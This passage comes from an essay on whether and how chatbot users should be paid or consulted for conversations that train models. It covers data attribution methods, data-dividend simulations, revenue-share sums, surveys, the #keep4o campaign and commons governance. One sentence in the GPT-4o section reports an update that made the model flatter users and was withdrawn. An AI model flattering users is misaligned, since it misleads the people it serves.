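To find one user's leave-one-out value, a company has to retrain the model without that user's data. For a billion users, it would have to retrain the model a billion times. The Shapley value takes far more computation because it requires the value of every possible group of contributors. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) note in *ANML* that there are about a million groups for 20 contributors and 10¹⁵ for 50. For the 1,000 Sorbian speakers, the number of groups has 302 digits. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes exact computation by either method as infeasible.

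One shortcut is to try a random sample of the orders in which data could be added, instead of all of them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 orders and a tiny stand-in model, on the assumption that data that helps the small model would also help a large one. Bax found fast exact formulas, but only for simple models, such as one that takes a majority vote among similar past cases. He also showed how to value a group that joins as a block, which would suit an association of Sorbian teachers.

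Paraschiv and Laoutaris grouped a film service's users into clusters with similar tastes and valued each cluster. They found that some users were worth up to four times as much as others. The more valuable users mostly rated popular films and agreed with other users about them. This method makes sense for predicting what most customers will watch, but a chatbot company that used it would probably pay very little for conversations in a rarely spoken language such as Upper Sorbian.

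The most widely studied shortcut is the influence function, which estimates what would happen without a training example but doesn't retrain the model. It uses gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's error on a piece of text would change if each weight rose slightly. For a training example *z* and a test sentence *q*:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the error, ∇*L* is its gradient, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. If a model had only one weight, with gradients of −2 for Hanka's correction and −3 for the test sentence, and a curvature of 4, the influence would be (−2 × −3) ÷ 4 = 1.5. The score is positive because raising the weight reduces both errors, so learning from her correction also helps with the test sentence.

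The formula holds only if training has ended at a point where any small change in the weights would increase the error. Neural networks rarely reach such a point, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, and the usual mathematical fixes make the formula measure something other than the effect of removing an example. A large model's Hessian is also far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

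### The first simulated data dividends

A data dividend is a payment to people from the earnings of systems trained on their data. After California's governor proposed one in 2019, Vincent, Li and colleagues at Northwestern University tested how such payments might turn out. Their paper, *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), used ten standard machine-learning tasks, including predicting incomes, detecting heart disease, filtering spam and recognising pictures of clothes. The training sets ranged from 242 to about 420,000 records.

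The researchers estimated each record's influence on the model's error, then converted the estimates into payments. Some records make a model worse, but the researchers assumed that nobody would agree to be charged for bad data, so they tried four rules that never produce a negative payment. The table applies each rule to three invented people who share €30 and whose data has influences of −2, 1 and 5. The last column gives the simulation results as the median payment of the worse-paid group divided by that of the better-paid group, averaged over comparisons by sex, age and race.

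| Rule | Payments for −2, 1 and 5 | Ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shift: raise every score until the lowest is zero | €0, €9, €21 | 1.0 |
| Absolute value: ignore minus signs, then shift | €6, €0, €24 | 0.56 |
| Clipping: count negative scores as zero | €0, €5, €25 | 0.24 |
| Binning: pay the upper half twice as much as the lower half | €6, €12, €12 | 0.7 |

The absolute-value rule pays for harmful data, which seems perverse. Vincent and colleagues defend it using the example of a handwritten 7 with a bar through it. It may make a model worse at recognising ordinary 7s, but developers also learn from it that their collection is missing a common way of writing the number.

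The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 100 if one person gets everything. American incomes scored 39.1 and Finnish incomes 25.9. When each person had supplied one record, the shift rule produced Gini scores near zero. Absolute value and clipping produced scores of about 80 on some tasks. In the income task, a few people received 25 to 50 times the average payment.

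If one record is extremely harmful, the shift rule adds a large number to everybody's score, and the differences between ordinary people nearly disappear. This probably explains much of the equality under this rule. A company could achieve the same result by paying everyone equally, without measuring anything.

Two of the tasks used product and business reviews, and some people wrote many more than others. These prolific reviewers received most of the money, even under the shift rule. When the researchers instead added up each person's influence before applying the rule, the Gini index was at most 1.6, because helpful and harmful reviews partly cancelled out.

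The gaps between demographic groups are harder to defend. Under the absolute-value rule, the median man in the income task received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In a German credit task, people under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people. These gaps did not reflect effort, since each person contributed one row of data. A company that paid by influence could end up paying women less for the same contribution, and might not notice unless it checked.

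Vincent and colleagues also checked the influence estimates by retraining models without the record. The correlation between the estimates and the true effects was 0.93 for the simplest kind of model and 0.63 for a second kind. For a neural network that recognised clothes, which was vastly smaller than the neural networks behind chatbots, it was only 0.24, so the estimates explained about 6% of the variation in the true effects. The correlation rose to 0.79 for the network's 50 most influential records. The method could therefore find a few outstanding contributors to a neural network, but payments to everyone else would be mostly noise.

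### What attribution can do for language models

Researchers have since adapted these methods to language models, and Sindlinger and colleagues tested them more strictly in November 2026. They trained pairs of small models of the same type as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In each pair, one model learned from the full collection of text, and the other from the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, it presumably did so from the sentences the second model never saw, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences among the most influential.

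The results varied widely with the type of target. With the best method and the largest collection of text, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained a target construction like "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the share was at most 30%, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the share was at most 35% in one collection and 26% in Wikipedia.

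Many of the other high-ranking sentences were less directly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia test, 66% of the top sentences mentioned just one of the two things that a fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both. Removing all the sentences that supported the facts lowered the models' accuracy by less than four percentage points, so many of their correct answers must have come from elsewhere or from lucky guesses. In such cases, there may be no particular sentence to pay for.

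Hanka's dual endings are grammar, which is the easier case. Even so, Slovenian texts might get some of the credit, because Slovenian also has a dual. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for larger models. They warn that mistaken attribution could lead to unfair compensation.

Better approximations would not remove every difficulty, because even exact calculations can rank the same data differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image model simple enough for them to compute the effects exactly. They ranked the training examples by the effect of removing each one, and again by the effect of giving it more weight. The two rankings differed. A company would have to choose one of these measures before it could pay anyone, and a contributor who would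 earn more under the other could reasonably ask for it.

Rewarding people for past data and pricing future data may also need different calculations. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best to train it on next. Hanka's correction may have mattered a great deal last year but be useless for further training now that the model has learned the dual.

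Some people would prefer a royalty each time their data helps with an answer, which would require a calculation for every answer. According to *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), computing even one gradient per question would take too much computation in a large generative model. Its method needs only two ordinary runs of an adjusted model per question, but a chatbot answers so many questions that the total computation could still be large.

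A person's data may be easier to value as a whole than record by record. Zahn and colleagues compared the two approaches on small datasets, the largest with 32,561 records, in which some contributors had supplied subtly bad data. Rating each contributor's data as a whole improved the model 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as rating single records. A company might likewise learn more from a year of Hanka's corrections than from any one of them. But it would have to know that they all came from her, which is difficult once it has removed user IDs. The scheme also gives low initial scores to newcomers and to people whose data nobody has verified, and this group includes most chatbot users.

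*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant text also makes attribution less accurate, and chatbot users often complain about the same things. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the problem is "still largely unsolved" and that attribution requires openness about training data, which commercial services don't offer. If OpenAI sent Hanka three cents, neither she nor anyone else outside the company could check the sum.

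### Why the price of data is so low

A perfect calculation would measure what Hanka's data adds to a model, but not what a company would pay for it in a market. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) builds on the fact that data, unlike most goods, isn't used up when someone uses it. Ten companies could train on the same corrections at once, so society gains most when data circulates widely. In the paper's economic model, a company that owns its customers' data tends to hoard it for fear of helping a competitor, and gives too little weight to customers' privacy. When consumers own the data, they sell it to many buyers and withhold what they want to keep private, which produces a nearly ideal outcome.

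That is the best economic argument for giving Hanka ownership. But it assumes she can sell easily, and the need for many separate licences could prevent that. An efficient market also doesn't guarantee her a good price.

A person's data can sell for a low price partly because other people's data can reveal the same things. Suppose Hanka and a colleague both know that their school may close. Each would want €10 to let a company learn this, but either one's chats would reveal it. If Hanka expects her colleague to sell, refusing won't keep the information private, so she may as well accept a few cents. Her colleague reasons the same way, and the company pays almost nothing for information that the two would have wanted €20 in total to disclose.

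*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) finds that this effect leads people to share more than is good for them as a group. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) reaches a related result in a model where a company buys data from consumers and resells it. As the number of consumers grows, the company can capture the entire value of the information.

Both models concern information about people, but a dual ending is not private. Its price falls simply because, as with A and B, a buyer with one copy has no use for another. In both cases, the price is low mostly because people sell separately.

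### An equal dividend

A company that can't trace contributions could pay every user the same amount. If it split 5% of $100 billion in yearly revenue among one billion users, each would get $5 a year. Paraschiv and Laoutaris object that an equal split may be unfair because some users contribute much more than others. But in the example of A, B and C, an equal split would give each person €3.33 instead of €3, €3 and €4, a smaller error than many influence estimates would produce.

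OpenAI's actual figures give a lower sum. The company ended November 2026 with $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* story. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg. The table uses exactly $50 billion and 1.2 billion people. Its last column counts only one user in ten as a contributor, perhaps because the rest refused to let their conversations be used for training or never corrected anything.

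| Share of revenue | Total per year | Per user | Per contributor, if one user in ten counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $0.04 | $0.42 |
| 1% | $500 million | $0.42 | $4.17 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $2.08 | $20.83 |
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.17 | $41.67 |
| 100% | $50 billion | $41.67 | $416.67 |

The first row uses the Cali Fund's revenue rate for genetic data. The calculation gives no reason to prefer one row over another, because nobody knows how much of OpenAI's revenue depends on its users' conversations. Paraschiv and Laoutaris likewise assume 5% or 10% and study only how to divide it.

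The number of people is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that one person with several accounts or devices can count more than once. If a fifth of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the 5% payment would rise to about $2.60. Growth in users can also shrink the payment if revenue stays the same. In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported about 200 million fewer users, each of whom would have received up to $2.50 from the same revenue. Neither count includes former users whose chats shaped earlier models.

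Contributors' payments also depend on whether the company shares revenue or profit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million. Contributors with a 5% share of operating profit would have received nothing. A 5% share of revenue would have been $850 million and raised the loss to about $1.4 billion. In the previous quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, and a 5% share of it would have been about $49 million. Revenue is the safer basis for contributors, though the company might raise its prices to recover the cost.

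These amounts are far below what some advocates of data payments have hoped for. Paraschiv and Laoutaris cite an estimate that a family of four could one day earn up to $20,000 a year from its data, if automation matures and companies pay fairly. That maximum is $5,000 per person, and paying it to each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would cost $6 trillion a year, 120 times OpenAI's present revenue. The estimate depends on a future economy in which AI earns vastly more than it does now.

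With a 5% dividend, Hanka would get $2.08 a year, and the cost of sending it might use up much of that. If 20,000 speakers of Upper Sorbian used ChatGPT, their payments would total about $42,000 a year, which could pay someone part-time to write textbooks or check the model's grammar.

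## What users ask for: surveys and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Hanka might welcome a payment of $2.08 a year, resent it, or not care. Surveys could show how common each reaction is, but pollsters have mostly asked whether people mind companies training on their data and whether the public should share in AI companies' wealth. They have rarely asked whether people whose conversations improved a model should be able to keep using it, help decide what happens to it, or be paid. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT did make demands about a particular model, and researchers have sorted and counted their posts.

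### How people feel about training on their chats

In an online survey of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, and 30% were very uncomfortable, according to DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*. The company set quotas for age, gender and region but reported unweighted results. It also sells a private chatbot, so it benefits from such findings. DuckDuckGo presents the 58% as how people feel once they know how companies use their chats. If respondents were first told, for example, that courts can demand chats and employees can read them, that may have increased the discomfort they reported.

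Only 7% of Meta's users in Germany wanted the company to train AI on their personal data, according to a Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 users commissioned by the privacy group noyb (*only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, 2025). Wanting this is a high bar, since many people tolerate uses of their data that they would never ask for. The dispute was also mainly about social media accounts rather than chats. noyb used the figure to argue that Meta's training was unlawful, and it mentioned possible damages of €500 per user, but not a share of Meta's earnings from its models.

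S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) reports a similar worry among a representative sample of American consumers. When asked about the future of generative AI, 51.3% named risks to their data privacy as a concern. Respondents could choose from more than a dozen options, including job losses, and picked none more often than data privacy.

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which another organisation received the user's conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including who received the chats, why they received them, and whether the user had consented. People found the sharing more appropriate if they had consented, if the chats were anonymous, or if someone had removed identifying details. The purpose, which ranged from training future models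 to personalised advertising and fighting terrorism, made no detectable difference.

This suggests that people care more about whether they are asked and protected than about training itself. But the scenarios all involved passing chats to someone else, so the findings apply only loosely to a company that trains on its own users' conversations.

Tran and colleagues also came closest to asking about payment. On average, participants refused to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. That offer was for new and very private data, so the refusals are weak evidence of what people would want for a corrected sentence. In a more useful survey, researchers would offer money for ordinary chats. They could also tell half the respondents that their conversations had helped to train a model, then ask everyone who should have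 a say in running it.

### Polls on sharing AI companies' wealth

In early June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults which of seven policies they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular choice, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay all Americans a dividend from the money. Later that month, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 69% were in favour. Verasight found the strongest support, 81%, among people aged 18 to 29.

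The 39.9% and the 69% concern different policies, but the question format probably explains some of the gap. People can skip an idea they mildly like when ticking items on a list, but they have to judge a proposal they are asked about on its own. In July, Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. The article doesn't give the sample size or the exact question.

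Each of these polls concerns a benefit for everyone. The stock transfer comes from a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes him as saying that AI "was not created out of thin air". That hints at an argument for rewarding contributors, but the shares would belong to the American public, including people who have never used a chatbot. Hanka, who lives in Germany, would get nothing no matter how many corrections she had made. The polls therefore show considerable American support for sharing AI's earnings, but not whether anyone thinks contributors deserve a larger share.

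### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested, often under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model as an option for subscribers. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

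On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. The company said it had restored the model the previous summer because some subscribers needed more time to switch their work to a new model and liked GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and given users more control over their tone. It also said that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people used, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

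The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) argued that this figure was misleading because OpenAI had counted about 800 million people, most of them free users who couldn't select GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whom it had counted. If the campaign is right, about 800,000 people chose the model each day. If one user in twenty had a subscription that included GPT-4o, then 2% of those subscribers chose it. That is still a small minority, but 800,000 people a day is a lot for one product.

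Developers could still use a November 2024 version of GPT-4o outside ChatGPT, through OpenAI's programming interface, when Wu checked in August 2026. OpenAI had removed the latest version from that interface on 17 February. The remaining access helps people who can write software or pay someone who does.

### What the posts asked for

Wu collected 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had defined, and 57,419 posts were clear enough to analyse. The most common theme was how OpenAI had treated its users (15.3%), followed by people's experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%).

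About 40% of these posts gave a reason for keeping the model. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | What it covers | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | Emotional support, companionship, grief at losing a bond | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and response quality | Warmth, humour, understanding of context | 30.6% |
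| User rights and legitimacy | Payment, reliance, contribution, consent, fair treatment | 29.2% |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | Newer models that can't do the same | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | Accessibility, equality, collective knowledge, co-creation | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and collaborative history | Established routines and shared work | 11.4% |

Nearly half of the posts, 27,560, made a specific demand. Again, one post could make several.

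| Demand | Posts | Share of posts making a demand | Nearest kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform accountability, such as an explanation or apology | 12,748 | 46.3% | A weak form of voice |
| Restore or maintain access | 11,613 | 42.1% | Access |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 20.8% | Access to the model as it was |
| User autonomy | 5,463 | 19.8% | Mostly individual choice |
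| Stop stigmatising users | 3,563 | 12.9% | None |
| Rights and welfare of users or AI | 3,371 | 12.2% | Mixed |
| Fair transition and replacement | 3,203 | 11.6% | Access for a time |
| Long-term preservation and independent use | 976 | 3.5% | Access, including to the weights |
| Other specific demands | 377 | 1.4% | Mixed |
| Specific redress, such as refunds | 311 | 1.1% | Compensation for a loss |

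Few posts clearly made a voice claim. People who demanded accountability wanted OpenAI to explain itself or answer them. Those who demanded autonomy mostly wanted to choose their own model, which isn't necessarily a demand for a say in which models OpenAI offers. People who demanded redress weren't making a benefit claim either, because they wanted refunds or credits for losing the model rather than a share of what it earned.

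Wu doesn't count requests for open weights separately. The 976 posts about preservation and independent use also include requests for archived versions, exported conversations and local copies, so fewer than 976 asked for the weights by this count. The count may have missed some requests, because the coding recorded at most two demands per post besides access. It also ignored hashtags, so a post with little more than #OpenSource4o wouldn't have counted. Posts in this category appealed to public value (27.1%) and users' rights (25.8%) more often than to trust and attachment (15.2%).

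Reporting these numbers with decimals overstates their certainty. Wu checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, but nobody has yet tested the coding of demands in the same way. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, five language models scored between 0.64 and 0.76 on the six main reasons. A human coder's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for collaborative history to 0.80 for lack of alternatives. This agreement is high enough to show that attachment was a common reason, but the small gap between interaction style and user rights could easily come from coding errors.

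The campaign published its own analysis in May 2026, which allows a rough comparison with Wu's (#Keep4o Community, 2026). It covered the same number of posts from the same months, so the two datasets probably have a common source. It used different categories and found a reason in only about 14,000 posts, compared with Wu's 22,879. Trust in the relationship was still the most common reason, at 36%. The failure of substitutes accounted for 18%, ten points below Wu's figure for a similar category. The result for attachment therefore seems fairly robust, while the others depend more on how the researcher defines the categories.

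### The work of getting used to a model

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, February 2026) studied the first protest more closely, covering 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both.

Some people who depended on GPT-4o had worked hard to learn its quirks and how to phrase requests, and had built workflows around its answers. Lai calls this "articulation work". One person in a creative business described the model as a partner and its sudden removal as a huge blow. Others had put similar effort into building a relationship with the model, and complained that using a new one was like meeting a new person.

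This labour differs from the labour behind a contribution claim. Hanka might discover that her chatbot makes fewer mistakes if she first pastes in a table of dual endings. That changes her habits but not the model's weights, unless the company trains on the chat. She benefits from the discovery while the model is available, and it loses much of its value to her when the company replaces the model. She therefore has a reason to ask for notice, time to adapt or continued access, but no obvious reason to ask for a share of the company's earnings.

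A user's contribution to training may carry over to later models after the original is retired. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A newer model could therefore satisfy a contributor who wants to use what she helped improve, but not someone who misses GPT-4o's manner. Attachment and reliance are better arguments than contribution for keeping a particular old model.

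Lai also examined how people wrote about losing the choice of model. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6%) also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that mentioned no loss of choice or only hinted at one. The first group is small, and Lai calls the pattern suggestive. The campaign claimed in its press release that the study proved the uprising was "mathematically predictable". It also said that removing GPT-4o had been shown to cause a "neurological" form of bereavement, but Lai had studied only posts.

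### The campaign's case

Three days before the retirement, the campaign demanded that OpenAI restore access in ChatGPT, release the text-only weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and publish a signed apology. It threatened mass subscription cancellations. It argued that disabled users relied on the model, that subscribers had paid for it, that OpenAI had broken its promises, and that a model so many people depended on was a "public utility". It didn't argue that users had trained GPT-4o, although that would have been an obvious argument for releasing the weights.

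By May the demands were more modest. #Keep4o Community asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users, or to offer it as an add-on for an extra fee, with daily limits of perhaps 50,000 or 200,000 tokens. It pointed out that Anthropic had kept an older model, Claude Opus 3, available to subscribers. The campaigners were asking only for access, and they offered to pay OpenAI more for it rather than asking for a share of its revenue.

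Their strongest argument concerns what OpenAI led them to expect. According to the campaign, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, and said in October 2025 that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. People then renewed their subscriptions. Two weeks is hardly plenty of notice for someone who has built a business around a model, although saying there were "no plans" wasn't a promise to keep it. This argument supports a longer transition, or a refund for subscribers who had recently renewed. It applies equally to subscribers who had refused to let OpenAI train on any of their chats.

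The campaign also cites its own survey, which had 604 respondents in February and 645 by May. It reports that 95% of respondents with health conditions or disabilities who had tried another model found that it couldn't replace GPT-4o, and that nobody who had tried GPT-5.2 found it adequate for their accessibility needs. The figures can't show how common such experiences are, because respondents chose to take part in a survey by people campaigning for the model, and satisfied users of newer models had little reason to answer. Comparisons with the effects of antidepressants are weaker still, because respondents rated their own lives before, during and after they had stable access to GPT-4o, and there was no comparison group.

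The survey is more useful as evidence that some disabled people relied heavily on GPT-4o. Among respondents with disabilities, 27% called it a critical or essential aid, and that kind of need is a serious reason to give them access.

The posts have a similar limitation. If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection equal less than 1% of that number. Those accounts averaged nearly ten posts each. In Lai's smaller collection, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. The campaign therefore shows what GPT-4o's most committed users wanted, but most users may have wanted something else. Even a unanimous demand wouldn't establish what OpenAI owed them.

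### Who argued from having trained the model?

Nobody has counted how many people argued that they deserved something because they had helped train GPT-4o. Wu's category for user rights groups contribution with payment, reliance and consent. A separate category of demands, on rights and welfare, includes rights arising from co-creation, the moral status of AI and the dignity of human relationships with it. "Co-creation" may also refer to writing a story with the chatbot rather than training it. The number of posts that appealed to training could be anywhere from a handful to several thousand.

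The argument that users' conversations had helped train the model was probably a minor one. Lai's ten categories were drawn from the posts, and none of them concerns training. A campaign that collected many complaints against OpenAI also left this argument out of its press release.

One petition on Change.org, *GPT's Users Demand Compensation for Model Training Contributions*, did make the argument to OpenAI: "We were the dataset". It asked the company to disclose what it had trained on, pay for every "identifiable or substantive contribution" through a royalty fund, credit the people who had trained its models, and use their data only with consent they could withdraw at any time. It did not ask for continued access or a vote. In April 2026 it appeared to have five signatures.

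The demands are harder to meet than the campaign's request to keep an old model available for an extra fee. OpenAI would have to identify which contributions mattered, and attribution methods can't yet do that reliably for ordinary users. It would also have to honour a withdrawal of consent after the data had changed the weights, which might mean retraining the model.

Most online petitions fail because hardly anyone sees them, so five signatures don't show that users reject royalties. The GPT-4o campaign had a deadline, press coverage and thousands of people who had lost the same thing on the same day. Contributors lose nothing they would notice when a company trains on their chats, and many don't know that it happens. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and people who don't know that are unlikely to ask for royalties.

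## Pools of conversations governed as a commons

Hanka could download her chats and pool them with those of other Upper Sorbian speakers, without waiting for a company to pay her or ask her opinion. The group would control the collection and offer it to developers on its own terms. Such a collection would be a commons, a resource that a defined community holds and manages under rules it can change. Researchers have studied shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for decades and have some evidence about which rules go with success, though chats differ from pastures in important ways.

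### Hardin's pasture

The best-known argument against sharing a resource comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay in *Science*. Hardin describes a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders use it, and one more cow would earn its owner €100 but do €150 worth of damage through overgrazing. The ten share the damage equally, so the owner loses only €15 and comes out €85 ahead, while the group is €50 worse off. Every herder faces the same choice, so they keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture.

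Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, list four mistakes in this argument. Hardin described a resource that anyone may use rather than one that a group manages. He assumed that the herders barely communicate and consider only their immediate gain, and he offered only two remedies, private ownership and government control. He later narrowed his claim in an encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, where he wrote that an "unmanaged commons" inevitably ends in ruin.

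### Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for this work, showed that many groups do manage shared resources, some of them for centuries. She and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies and looked for the rules that the lasting arrangements had in common. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls rereading cases for weeks without finding any. The successful groups had very different rules, so she looked for more general regularities, and in 1990 she published eight:

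1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. What people may take fits local conditions and is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
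7. Governments accept the group's right to make its own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones that handle what they share.

Ostrom had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the theory that a punishment should outweigh the offender's gain, so it puzzled her that many groups set the first fine far too low for that. She came to see the small fine as a way of informing offenders that somebody had noticed and that the others still trusted them.

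In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine mainly theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. They also coded 77 individual cases. For every principle, at least twice as many cases fitted the theory as contradicted it, though the result for nested groups was statistically the weakest.

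These comparisons don't establish that the rules cause success. Neighbours who already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on fines and to avoid overgrazing. Cox and colleagues also relied on each original author's judgment of whether a community had succeeded, and many case descriptions didn't mention every principle. The principles may also work only in combination, which is why *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016) examined sets of them across 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry.

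### What can run out in a dataset

When one cow eats a tuft of grass, no other cow can have it. Hess and Ostrom call this property subtractability. Most knowledge, including Hanka's corrections, lacks it, so people can't deplete the text by using it.

A shared pool of conversations needs people to strip names out of the chats, correct mistakes, pay for storage and respond to deletion requests. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Hess and Ostrom to argue that this labour and infrastructure can run out even though the text can't. People's willingness to contribute can also run out, for example if someone republishes a private message or a rich company takes all the data and gives nothing back.

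The main danger is therefore neglect. Suppose that keeping a collection clean costs €6,000 a year and that each of 20 developers gains €1,000 from using it. The work is worth €20,000 to them together, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Unlike the rules for a shared pasture, which are mainly needed to stop people from taking too much, the rules for a shared dataset are mainly needed to get people to contribute.

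### Rules for a pool of Upper Sorbian chats

Suppose Hanka and 200 other speakers start a pool. They first have to decide who belongs. Limiting membership to people who donate chats would exclude Hanka's aunt, who doesn't use a chatbot but receives letters written with one. The group could also admit speakers who check other people's chats for mistakes, so she could earn a vote without using a chatbot. Members also have to know that the rules exist. A nature reserve in Guatemala had clear boundaries on many maps, but in a survey of one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80% of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries, according to Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong.

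The group then has to decide what members may do. Ostrom and Edella Schlager separated five rights that people often lump together as ownership: to enter a resource, to harvest from it, to manage it, to exclude others, and to sell or lease any of these rights. In the pool, these would be the rights to read the chats, to download them for training, to set the rules, to decide who else gets in, and to sell the collection. Schlager found that coastal fishers could organise themselves with the first three rights and did better with the fourth, while the right to sell mattered less than economists had claimed. The Sorbian group could also do without the right to sell, so that a bare majority couldn't sell everything to one company.

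None of these rights gives Hanka a claim to use the company's new model, which is the access that matters for her lessons. She could read and download every chat in the pool and still have no account on the model. Managing the pool would give her a real say, but only in how outsiders use the pool's copies.

People should take from the pool in proportion to what they give. Members and schools could download the chats for free, while companies would either pay a yearly fee towards the upkeep or return a cleaned-up version of the data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) includes "just rewards" among its values for governing language data, meaning a right for individuals or communities to share in the financial and social benefits. If the pool made a profit, the group could more easily spend it fairly on a shared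 purpose, such as Sorbian textbooks, than on individual payments, which would require working out what each chat was worth.

Members could vote on the rules once a year and leave routine decisions to a small committee. They would need to monitor the committee, because Ostrom warns that when a local elite makes most of the rules, the rules tend to benefit the elite.

Members can monitor incoming chats for private details and bad grammar, which is tedious but feasible. Finding out what a developer did with a download is much harder, because nobody can reliably trace a model's answer to the text behind it. The group could require developers to register and report which models they trained. It could also add a few invented sentences that appear nowhere else. A model that reproduced them would probably have trained on the pool. Members might need a stake in the pool to do this work. In a study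 of 130 forests that Ostrom cites, local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and forests were in better condition where this monitoring took place.

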